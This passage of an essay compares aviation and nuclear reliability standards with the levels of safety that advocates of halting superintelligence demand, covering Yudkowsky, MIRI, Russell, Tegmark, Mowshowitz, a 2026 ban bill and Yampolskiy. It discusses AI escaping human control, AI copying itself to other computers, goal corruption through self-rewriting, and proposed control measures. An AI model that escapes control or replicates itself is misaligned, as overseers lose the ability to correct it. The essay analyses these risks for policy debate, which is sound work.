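The obvious way to gain confidence is to run the system and see whether it fails. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Engineers who want 99% confidence that λ is below one in a billion have to run the test for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of getting through it:

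e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100) / λ ≈ 4.6 / 10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours.

One machine would need about 525,000 years of testing, and the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying 3 million hours a year, would need about 1,500 years. If the system failed once during testing, the engineers would need 6.6 billion hours in total to reach the same confidence. If they changed the design in any way that might matter, they would have to start again. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real service.

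The nuclear industry cannot use this method to show that reactors meet even their much looser benchmark. To be 99% confident that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the industry would need about 46,000 reactor-years without any core damage. By 2012 the world's power reactors had run for only about 15,000 reactor-years, and several had suffered core damage.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined possible ways around the problem for software. One was to have separate teams write different versions of a program and run them side by side. If each version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of two versions failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But separate teams tend to make similar mistakes,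 especially on the hardest parts of a problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program and ran a million test cases on them. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that confirming independence accurately enough would take an infeasible amount of testing, which the extra versions were supposed to avoid.

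Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what engineers can infer from a run without failures. If engineers know nothing about the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. Engineers can be more confident if they start with good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but then most of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the run itself. Littlewood and Strigini also considered the other kinds of evidence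 available, including good engineering practice, and found that even all of them together could not justify such extreme figures for complex software.

The most promising reply since then relies on the fact that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out. A program either contains a dangerous fault or it does not, so if engineers are 99% sure that it contains none, they can be at least 99% sure that it will never cause a catastrophe, however long the fleet flies. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed this argument in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013) and showed how a record of flights without failures can strengthen the prediction.

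Littlewood and John Rushby used a related idea in 2012 for systems with a simple backup. Suppose the main program fails on 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when it has to act, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any faults. They proved that the probability of both failing is at most the product of these figures, or one in a million. This doesn't require assuming that the two programs fail independently, because a faultless backup cannot share the main program's mistakes.

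A formal proof could justify 99% confidence that a small backup program has no dangerous faults, but that figure is still a judgement. Engineers could check its calibration by counting how many earlier programs from the same process turned out to have dangerous faults, but there are few such programs. Even 99% confidence is far from showing that the risk is one in a billion.

### What engineers rely on instead

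Since manufacturers can't measure such low risks directly, they build up their confidence from things they can measure or understand.

Some of the confidence in aircraft comes from physics. Engineers know how metal weakens under repeated loads, so they can use a test rig to bend a wing through several lifetimes of flights within a few years. They also design the wing to survive 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. The FAA recommends margins like this partly to cover unforeseen adverse conditions.

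Individual parts are easier to test than whole systems because they don't need to be nearly as reliable. To be 99% confident that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 460,000 hours of testing without a failure, which they can get by running 100 copies for a little over six months. They can also follow industry standards for testing equipment against vibration, heat and lightning.

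Redundancy turns fairly reliable parts into a very reliable system. Suppose the main part of a system has a one in a million chance of failing in any hour, and its backup has a one in a thousand chance of having already broken without anyone noticing. The chance of losing both in a given hour is one in a billion. The FAA uses these figures to explain why hidden failures matter. If mechanics inspect the backup half as often, it could stay broken for twice as long, which would double the risk.

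This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. One fire could destroy both parts, or one mechanic could make the same mistake on both. The FAA therefore treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. It also tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. This rule protects passengers even when the estimated failure rates are badly wrong.

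Design mistakes are harder to quantify. The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complicated system may be impossible. Manufacturers can instead use "development assurance", a controlled process for writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The worse the effects of a failure would be, the more rigorous the process has to be. Development assurance gives good grounds for thinking that the engineers have found their mistakes, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

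Past service also provides evidence. If a new system closely resembles one that has worked well on many aircraft, the FAA may accept that record and expert judgement without any calculation, but the manufacturer must demonstrate the resemblance. If the system is novel and there are no good data, the manufacturer should make more cautious assumptions, which it may relax as experience accumulates. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts assumed for individual components in the nuclear industry have generally agreed with operating experience.

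Nuclear plants also have several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. The operator tries to prevent faults, then to stop a fault from damaging the core, then to contain any radioactive material, and finally to protect the public if some escapes. According to the NRC, one of the main purposes of defence in depth is to guard against failures that nobody has thought of, since no calculation can include them.

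The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore the conclusion of an argument, and nobody has measured it when an airliner first carries passengers. Much of the argument depends on how similar the new airliner is to older ones. High confidence in this sense requires much more than a good test record.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The model had made fewer than a million flights, so even if they averaged three hours each, its crash rate was several hundred times higher than one per billion flight hours.

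The cause in both cases was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing had added it because the model's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

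The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures should have ruled this out, but it applies only to failures the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher than a catastrophic classification would have and did not require a second sensor. It assumed the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

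The checks that should have caught this also failed. During development, Boeing changed MCAS to let it move the tail about four times as far as originally designed, and important FAA officials did not know. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the model might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the correct procedure but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash followed within five months.

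This could happen without anyone miscalculating a sensor's failure rate, because Boeing had misjudged the severity of the failure and so applied the wrong standard to it. Its wrong assumption about pilots undermined every conclusion that depended on it, as a wrong world model would in a mathematical proof.

US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, until Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act. In 2020 Congress passed a law to reform certification, and the FAA revised its circular partly to make manufacturers document how quickly pilots would have to respond to failures. Manufacturers should now check with pilots and other specialists that the crew would notice a failure and have time to deal with it. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to assign a probability to pilots' errors. If a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive,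 manufacturers can assume in their analysis that the crew will respond correctly.

### Reactor accidents and the calculated risks

Reactors allow a more direct test, because enough of them have run for long enough to compare calculated accident rates with actual ones. Siu and colleagues made this comparison after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when critics complained that the calculations were far too optimistic.

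The actual rates come from dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. The answer depends heavily on what one counts:

- One researcher counted 11 accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, including some at early experimental reactors, which is about 1 in 1,300.
- Another counted only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and treated Fukushima's three damaged reactors as one accident. That gave about 1 in 5,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,600.
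- For reactors of roughly the same type as Fukushima's, with its three reactors counted separately, the figure was about 1 in 600.

By contrast, the calculated frequencies for American boiling water reactors, the type used at Fukushima, ranged from about 1 in 12,500 a year at the worst plant to 1 in 250,000 at the best.

Siu and colleagues objected that the historical averages combine Soviet, Japanese and American plants, which have different designs, rules and local hazards, and don't account for the improvements that operators have made since each accident. Counting Fukushima as three accidents also treats three failures with one cause as if they were unrelated. And there have been too few accidents to estimate the true rate precisely.

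These are fair objections, but they don't explain the whole difference. The most lenient count is three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. If every reactor had been as risky as the worst American one in the calculations, the expected number would be 1.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 12%, which is unlucky but not very surprising. If every reactor had been as safe as the best one, that chance would be about 1 in 30,000. So the record is compatible with the more cautious calculations, but it rules out the world's reactors as a whole being nearly as safe as those in the most optimistic ones. It doesn't show that the figure for any particular American plant is wrong.

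Fukushima also shows how redundancy can fail. The plant had several emergency generators, but the tsunami was much higher than its designers had allowed for, and it flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. An analysis that assumed the generators would fail independently would have made losing them all look almost impossible.

Earlier calculations had missed or barely examined whole categories of accident. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables serving several safety systems at once. The first major study of reactor risk, published in final form that year, included only a cursory analysis of the fire, and analysts later developed detailed models of fires. Analysts had also concentrated on reactors running at full power, until a French study in 1990 found that core damage could sometimes be about as likely during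 shutdown or at low power. The NRC then commissioned studies of two American plants, and analysts in many countries now include shutdown in their calculations.

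## Which standard the advocates of a halt ask for

The best-known advocates of a halt mostly ask for high confidence, and some of them have said they do not want a mathematical proof. But several have also used words such as "provably", "proofs" and "absolute certainty", so critics have had some reason to think they demand proof. Few advocates say how low the risk must be. The sponsors of the main US bill would keep their ban whatever the evidence.

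### What Yudkowsky meant by "provably correct"

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. He called an AI whose goals are good for humanity a "Friendly AI", and critics often accused him of demanding AI that was "provably friendly". In a 2013 essay, his colleagues at MIRI said they could not find him using that phrase. A reader soon pointed out similar phrases, which MIRI added to the essay in 2014. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. That December he wrote that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic".

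In a 2005 mailing-list comment, Yudkowsky considered an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code many times. If each rewrite had a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, independently of the others, the probability that the goals were still intact after 10,000 rewrites would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. More careful testing would make each error less likely, but errors would still accumulate. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could prove each rewrite correct before making it, as engineers can prove a processor design correct with the help of a computer. Errors would then not accumulate, since a proof does not become less reliable as it gets longer. He wrote that the critical property of proof was "not that it's certain", because the axioms might be inconsistent.

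Yudkowsky asked for proofs about how a program changes itself. Such a proof would not show that the program is harmless, because an AI could preserve goals that were bad from the start.

In its 2013 essay, MIRI rejected the proof standard. It argued that no AI can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because specifications can be incomplete and proofs can contain errors, and that the purpose of a proof is to give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. Yet in the same essay, MIRI summed up its message as saying that an AI might work if its makers prove it correct, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

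That sentence makes proof necessary for safety but not sufficient. It falls short of the proof standard, since a developer with the proof would still face some risk. But a critic who wrote in 2013 that MIRI wanted proofs would have been right, and could fairly have asked whether anyone proves a whole airliner correct. MIRI partly answered this in a footnote saying it did not expect anyone to verify an entire AI. Perhaps only the top layer, which controls the rest, would need a proof.

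### Why Yudkowsky and Soares name no threshold

By 2022 Yudkowsky was willing to accept much less. In his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, was lethally difficult even without requiring proof of alignment or absolute certainty that the AI would not kill everyone. He said he would accept a powerful AI that would carry out one crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

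Yudkowsky accepted terms on which no regulator would approve an airliner because he was describing an emergency. He assumed that several groups would soon be able to build such an AI, and that one of them would kill everyone unless somebody carried out the crucial task of preventing it. A patient who will otherwise die within a week might reasonably agree to an operation that kills half the people who have it, but would refuse those odds if it were safe to wait. A working international halt would make it safer to wait, so we can't infer from the 50% figure when Yudkowsky would lift one, although it does show that he was not demanding a proof.

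Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's companion website, they answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They think that a proof of how an AI will behave in the real world is probably impossible even in principle. Even if it were possible, they think it probably wouldn't be worth what it would take, and they "approve of society taking justified risks".

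Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how large a justified risk can be, because they think the present danger is far above any sensible limit. Suppose a superintelligence built with current methods had a 95% chance of killing everyone. Three governments that would tolerate risks of 10%, 1% and one in a million should all forbid the project, and they can agree on this without settling which limit is right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their warning to shouting that a car is heading for a cliff, rather than asking the driver to pull over because the seatbelts are faulty.

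This is a good reason not to argue about the threshold now, but only for people who accept an estimate close to theirs. If the risk were 2%, the first government would allow the project and the other two would forbid it. The threshold would also start to matter if the halt succeeded. If researchers spent 30 years on safety and reduced the risk from 95% to 5%, and then to 0.1%, somebody would have to decide when to end the halt, and the comparison with the car would no longer help.

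Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would create such a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that governments need to respond even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, as some other experts believe. They would postpone superintelligence "until proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented", which they say could take decades. "Proper" doesn't suggest a mathematical proof, so MIRI's current position is a version of the high-confidence standard, but an incomplete one because it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk.

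### Russell's certainty and Russell's numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He has used the language of both mathematical proof and high confidence, sometimes in the same document.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that people do not know how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) or ensure "with absolute certainty" that it remains safe. By AGI he meant AI that matches or exceeds humans in every relevant way. He was explaining why AGI would be dangerous, rather than saying what developers must show before they can go ahead, although his words, taken literally, describe the proof standard.

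Russell separately proposed that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before releasing them. He said governments regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. Regulators in those industries do not ask for absolute certainty. Russell also called further progress towards AGI, at current levels of safety, an "unacceptable risk", which suggests that he would accept a smaller one. His rule takes effect later than the Statement's, since a company could build a dangerous system without breaking the rule as long as it did not release the system.

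Russell thought that "safe" was too vague to serve as a legal requirement yet. As a minimum, he wanted "proofs" that AI systems would not cross certain red lines:

- copying themselves or breaking into other computers
- revealing classified information
- defaming real people.

He may have meant mathematical proofs. His long-term goal is for AI to be "provably safe and beneficial", and formal verification could help with the first red line. If an AI can reach other computers only through a small piece of verified software, engineers might prove that it cannot copy itself to them. Proving that an AI cannot defame anyone would be much harder. A statement is defamatory only if it is false and damages someone's reputation, so the engineers would need a formal account of the facts about every living person.

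He may instead have meant the kind of proof a drug company gives a regulator, since he introduced the red lines right after comparing AI with medicines. It is unclear from the statement which he meant. Either way, he described the red lines as necessary but not sufficient for safety, so a company could supply every required proof and still not have shown that its system is safe.

Russell was much more precise in a December 2025 interview with Damian Whitworth. He said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He presumably meant these as annual figures too. This standard asks for high confidence and specifies an acceptable level of risk, which few other advocates have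 done.

Russell's figure for meltdowns is much stricter than the ones regulators use. The NRC's benchmark for core damage, one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, is 1,000 times more permissive. If all the world's reactors just met the NRC's benchmark, there would be a meltdown about every 25 years, compared with about every 25,000 years under Russell's figure. One official figure matches Russell's, but it applies to accidents that kill 100 or more people, which are much worse than a typical meltdown. ONR's inspectors stop pressing operators to reduce the risk of such accidents once it falls to that level. In the accident at Three Mile Island, about half of the core melted and nobody died from the immediate effects.

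One can derive a limit for the risk of extinction from nuclear regulation, but the answer depends heavily on how one scales up from smaller accidents. Russell set his limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower than his limit for meltdowns. The same step from the NRC's benchmark would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. But extinction is much more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. If ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to an accident that killed exactly 100 people, and the permitted risk fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Russell's figure lies between these results.

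Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", but it isn't clear how he calculated this. Whitworth cites company leaders' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which range from 10% to 25%. Even 10% is 10 million times Russell's looser limit. Russell's smaller ratios would fit a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, which is roughly 10% spread over a century. Even at that rate, AI would be 100 times too dangerous under the loosest limit one can derive from the NRC's benchmark. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Russell thinks the gap is so wide that the exact threshold doesn't affect what governments should do now.

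In the same interview, he again spoke in terms of certainty. He compared building superintelligence to putting the whole world on an aeroplane that takes off and never lands. It would have to "work perfectly for ever", and nobody should board unless "we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". Being sure that the engineers did their job is compatible with his numbers, because it does not require being sure that the aircraft will never crash. The demand that it work perfectly for ever is harder to reconcile with them, because even a risk of one in a billion a year adds up if it continues for ever. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues from this point that only perfect safety is enough.

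The numbers are still a better guide to Russell's standard than the aeroplane analogy, because they are a direct answer to how much risk is too much. He has not always repeated them. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, which is within the range of the company leaders' estimates. A person can object to a risk that high without holding the proof standard.

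### Tegmark's guarantee and Tegmark's percentage

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which released the Statement. He has come closer to the proof standard than any of the other advocates here. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, described formal proof as "the only path to controllable AGI". They proposed three steps:

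1. Developers use AI to discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns these into "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. Manufacturers build powerful chips that check the proof and refuse to run any code without one.

The finished programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro considered too messy to verify. The plan is attractive because its guarantees would not depend on how clever the AI is, since even a superintelligence "can't do what's provably impossible". Anyone who wants to be sure that an AI will never lie, escape or invent a biological weapon would therefore have to run only versions that provably won't. Without a proof, they thought, hostile AIs would very likely find and exploit a weakness.

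The paper also contains weaker language. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the specifications to be "risk-commensurate", which implies stricter rules for more dangerous systems. They distinguished a world that turns out to be safe from one in which humanity has "extremely high confidence of safety". They also postponed the hardest specification, "don't drive humanity extinct", and suggested starting with easier problems, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

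Tegmark and Omohundro compared their policy to the approval of new drugs. A company must "prove to government-appointed experts" that its drug meets certain safety standards, they wrote, and an AI would similarly have to prove that it meets standards set for AI. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, which leave some doubt, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the AI to supply a proof that a machine could check. They used "prove" in both senses, so a reader could think they were asking for either standard.

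In May 2025 Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three of his students had proposed the calculation and named this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists behind the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of Compton's colleagues had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later said he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of this were slightly less than one in three million.

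Tegmark said he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wanted the companies building superintelligence to make the same calculation. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. "They have to calculate the percentage."

The proof standard would accept only zero risk, so a percentage would be of little use under it. But Tegmark did not say how low the Compton constant would have to be. If he meant Compton's own figure to be the limit, his estimate for AI would be 2.7 million times too high. He may have been more interested in persuading people than in setting a rule, since he hoped that several companies calculating the number and agreeing on it would create the political will for global safety regimes.

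Tegmark has also argued that developers should have to weigh risks against benefits. According to *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, an unofficial write-up of his case, he points out that companies in other dangerous industries must show independent experts that the risks are acceptable given the benefits. He reportedly complains that the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence.

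A standard that weighs risk against benefit differs from a fixed limit like Russell's. Doctors give cancer patients drugs that occasionally kill them, because the cancer is more likely to kill them, but no regulator would approve an equally dangerous headache pill. Similarly, someone who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases might accept a higher risk than someone who expected it to produce better advertising. How much higher would depend on how they weighed the cures against humanity's survival, a comparison drug regulators have never had to make.

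The comparison with drugs was already in the 2023 paper, so its reappearance isn't evidence that Tegmark changed his mind between 2023 and 2025 about whether proof is the only path. Proof would not be the only path if a company could bring the Compton constant down to an acceptable level by some other means.

More plausibly, Tegmark was making two separate claims. The 2023 paper is mainly about how to control an AGI, while the Compton constant is about how confident developers must be that they can control it before they go ahead. Both claims could be true, since a company might offer a formal proof as its main evidence that the constant is below one in a million, as long as it added the chance that its model of the world is wrong. On this interpretation, Tegmark and Omohundro were predicting that no other kind of evidence could make the number low enough, and the required limit would stay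 the same even if that prediction were wrong.

Tegmark's emphasis changed from asking for proofs to asking for percentages. A critic can fairly quote the 2023 paper to show that he wanted mathematical proofs. The paper is weaker evidence about the Statement, because his institute released the Statement more than two years later and it calls for a scientific consensus.

### "Not zero"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and signed the Statement, said on his blog, thezvi, that he understood it to mean nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying, and the risk of humanity losing control over the future, is "very low. Not zero, but far lower than it is now".

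He did not ask for zero risk, because he saw "big costs to not building it". He doubted that anyone could ever "prove" that a superintelligence is safe, but thought people could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. He read the Statement as asking developers for a strong case that going ahead is wise, or at least "not insane". He also thought it applied only to actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, not to AI research in general.

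Mowshowitz speaks only for himself, and other supporters have been less careful. He was partly replying to a supporter called Simeon, who had said that developers can prove safety before they build. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the Statement, repeated Dean Ball's phrase "until proven safe" without objecting to it. He suggested that the drafters had probably included this part as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Neither Simeon nor Kokotajlo said he meant a mathematical proof, and people often say "proven safe" about medicines. But supporters who describe the Statement this way can hardly blame critics for doing the same.

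The Statement's wording fits Mowshowitz's interpretation better. If the drafters had wanted a mathematical proof, they would have had little reason to ask for a "broad scientific consensus", since a computer can check a proof whether or not scientists agree with it. Scientists usually need a consensus when the evidence is strong but leaves room for judgement, as it does on the safety of vaccines.

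### A ban with no release condition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act treats superintelligence differently from other advanced AI. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions went to committee, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported later that autumn that the bill was still there.

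The bill would pause the development of AI systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

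This part of the bill resembles aircraft certification. Casar made a similar comparison, telling reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". The department would write the rules with help from its scientific advisers, so the level of acceptable risk would presumably depend on them.

The ban on superintelligence has no such ending. Sanders and Casar's summary says what would end the pause but gives no condition for lifting the ban, and Stan, who draws on the bill's text, also describes the ban as permanent. The department would enforce the ban and supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to the sponsors' announcement, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The announcement doesn't mention any way to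 apply for an exemption.

The bill's definition of superintelligence also leaves little room for evidence of safety. As introduced, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. (The sponsors' earlier summary had included AI that merely matched humans.) Both parts of the definition concern what a system can do rather than what it is likely to do, so a superintelligence would be illegal even if a company proved that it would never harm anyone.

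Congress can repeal any law, so a future Congress that became convinced of a system's safety could still allow it, but the bill sets no standard for judging safety. Sanders had taken a different approach in a March 2026 bill, which would stop the construction of new data centers "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). That condition requires Congress to pass a law, but it does not require anyone to show that a particular system is safe.

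Some supporters of the ban seem to hold a conditional view. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. He said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Someone with that view could support the bill today and want Congress to repeal it once the evidence changed.

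The table lists what each advocate has asked for:

| Advocate | Date | Wording | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2005 and 2008 | "provably correct" | Proofs about how an AI changes itself, without certainty that it is harmless |
| MIRI | 2013 | "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work" | Proof is necessary but gives no guarantee |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | Would accept a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people | Much looser than high confidence, but only in an emergency |
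| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | "No", when asked if they want provably safe AI | High confidence, with no level stated |
| Russell | 2023 | "absolute certainty" and "proofs", but also regulation like that of aviation | Ambiguous, but closer to high confidence |
| Russell | 2025 | Between one in 100 million and one in a billion | High confidence, with a stated level |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | 2023 | "the only path to controllable AGI" | Closest to the proof standard |
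| Tegmark | 2025 | "calculate the percentage" | High confidence, with no level stated |
| Mowshowitz | 2025 | "very low. Not zero" | High confidence, with no level stated |
| Sanders and Casar | 2026 | "permanently ban" | None, since no evidence would lift the ban |

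## The argument that only perfect safety is enough

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and a well-known supporter of a halt, does ask for certainty. He thinks that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concluded that nobody can solve the problem of controlling AI. He wrote that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at risk, and that anything short of "100% safe AI" is inadequate.

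Yampolskiy's version of the proof standard is complete certainty, which he believes nobody can reach, even with a mathematical proof. He once proposed formally verifying AI systems, but later decided that this might bring people to 99.9% and never to 100%. Besides the usual gaps in formal proofs, he pointed out that nobody knows how to prove things about the state of a person's mind.

His favourite comparison is with a perpetual motion machine, a physically impossible device that would run for ever without a source of energy. He said in June 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine". Developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay that way for a hundred years or more. In September 2026 he said on another podcast, The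 Great Simplification, that the machine must "never, ever have a single slip up", even if someone hacks it and no matter how much it improves itself.

Yampolskiy's policy hardened between the two interviews. In 2024 he wanted a pause until developers had certain safety capabilities, and a permanent ban only if those capabilities proved impossible. By 2026 he was saying that a pause is not enough. He also puts the odds that superintelligence will wipe out humanity above 99%, but he told The Great Simplification that the number expresses an impossibility, like the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, and isn't a precise estimate. When the host of Digital Disruption asked why he didn't say 100%, he answered that his argument might contain a mistake.

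### How a small risk becomes a certainty

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments from Fridman's podcast into premises. In Yampolskiy's case they found one that he had left unstated, that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely. The core of his argument is simpler than their full reconstruction:

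1. A superintelligence goes on acting without end.
2. Everything it does carries some risk of catastrophe.
3. Nobody can recover from the catastrophe, so one is enough.
4. So a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) gave an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." They supported it with a long list of picked locks, robbed vaults and hacked computers, so it is a generalisation from history, not a mathematical theorem.

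The argument is appealing because even a small constant risk accumulates. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a year given that none has happened yet, is always one in 10,000. The risk over a century is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. Over 10,000 years it is 63%, as it was for Yudkowsky's 10,000 rewrites. After 100,000 years, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about one in 22,000.

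Counting decisions instead of years gives more alarming results. If a superintelligence makes a billion independent decisions a day and each has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week. Yampolskiy's own example is a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, which is about 3 × 10^18 decisions. To keep the total risk below 1%, each independent decision would need a risk below about 1 in 3 × 10^20, which no amount of testing could confirm.

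These figures depend on what counts as a failure. When Yampolskiy told Fridman that people had got every large language model to do something its developers didn't intend, Fridman replied that this is a long way from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to a system's capabilities. But capability only limits how bad a mistake could be. A superintelligence that could kill everyone might also make minor mistakes, such as getting a train time wrong. The argument depends on every act carrying some risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't justify demanding software with no bugs at all.

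The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the third premise. Koçak and colleagues found that he and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether people could recover from an AI's failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. If he is right, most failures will not become catastrophes. But unless the countermeasures always work, some risk remains, and Yampolskiy could make the same argument with a lower probability of catastrophe.

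### Risks that shrink

More importantly, the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Some risk can remain every year without a catastrophe ever becoming certain, provided the risk shrinks fast enough.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. However many years' risks are added together (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on), the sum stays below 2%. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens can't be larger than that sum, so it also stays below 2%, even though no year is completely safe.

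There is an exact rule for when this works. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the hazard rates in successive years, each below 1. The chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

and it is greater than zero exactly when r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. To see why, note that 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), so the chance of surviving N years is at most e^(−(r₁ + … + r_N)). If the sum grows without limit, this shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, there must be some year after which all the remaining risks add up to less than one half, which leaves a better than even chance of surviving them all. The chance of reaching that year is also above zero, because each earlier risk is below 1.

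The table compares four hazard rates that all start at 1%:

| Risk in year n | Total over 100 years | Total over 10,000 years | Total for ever |
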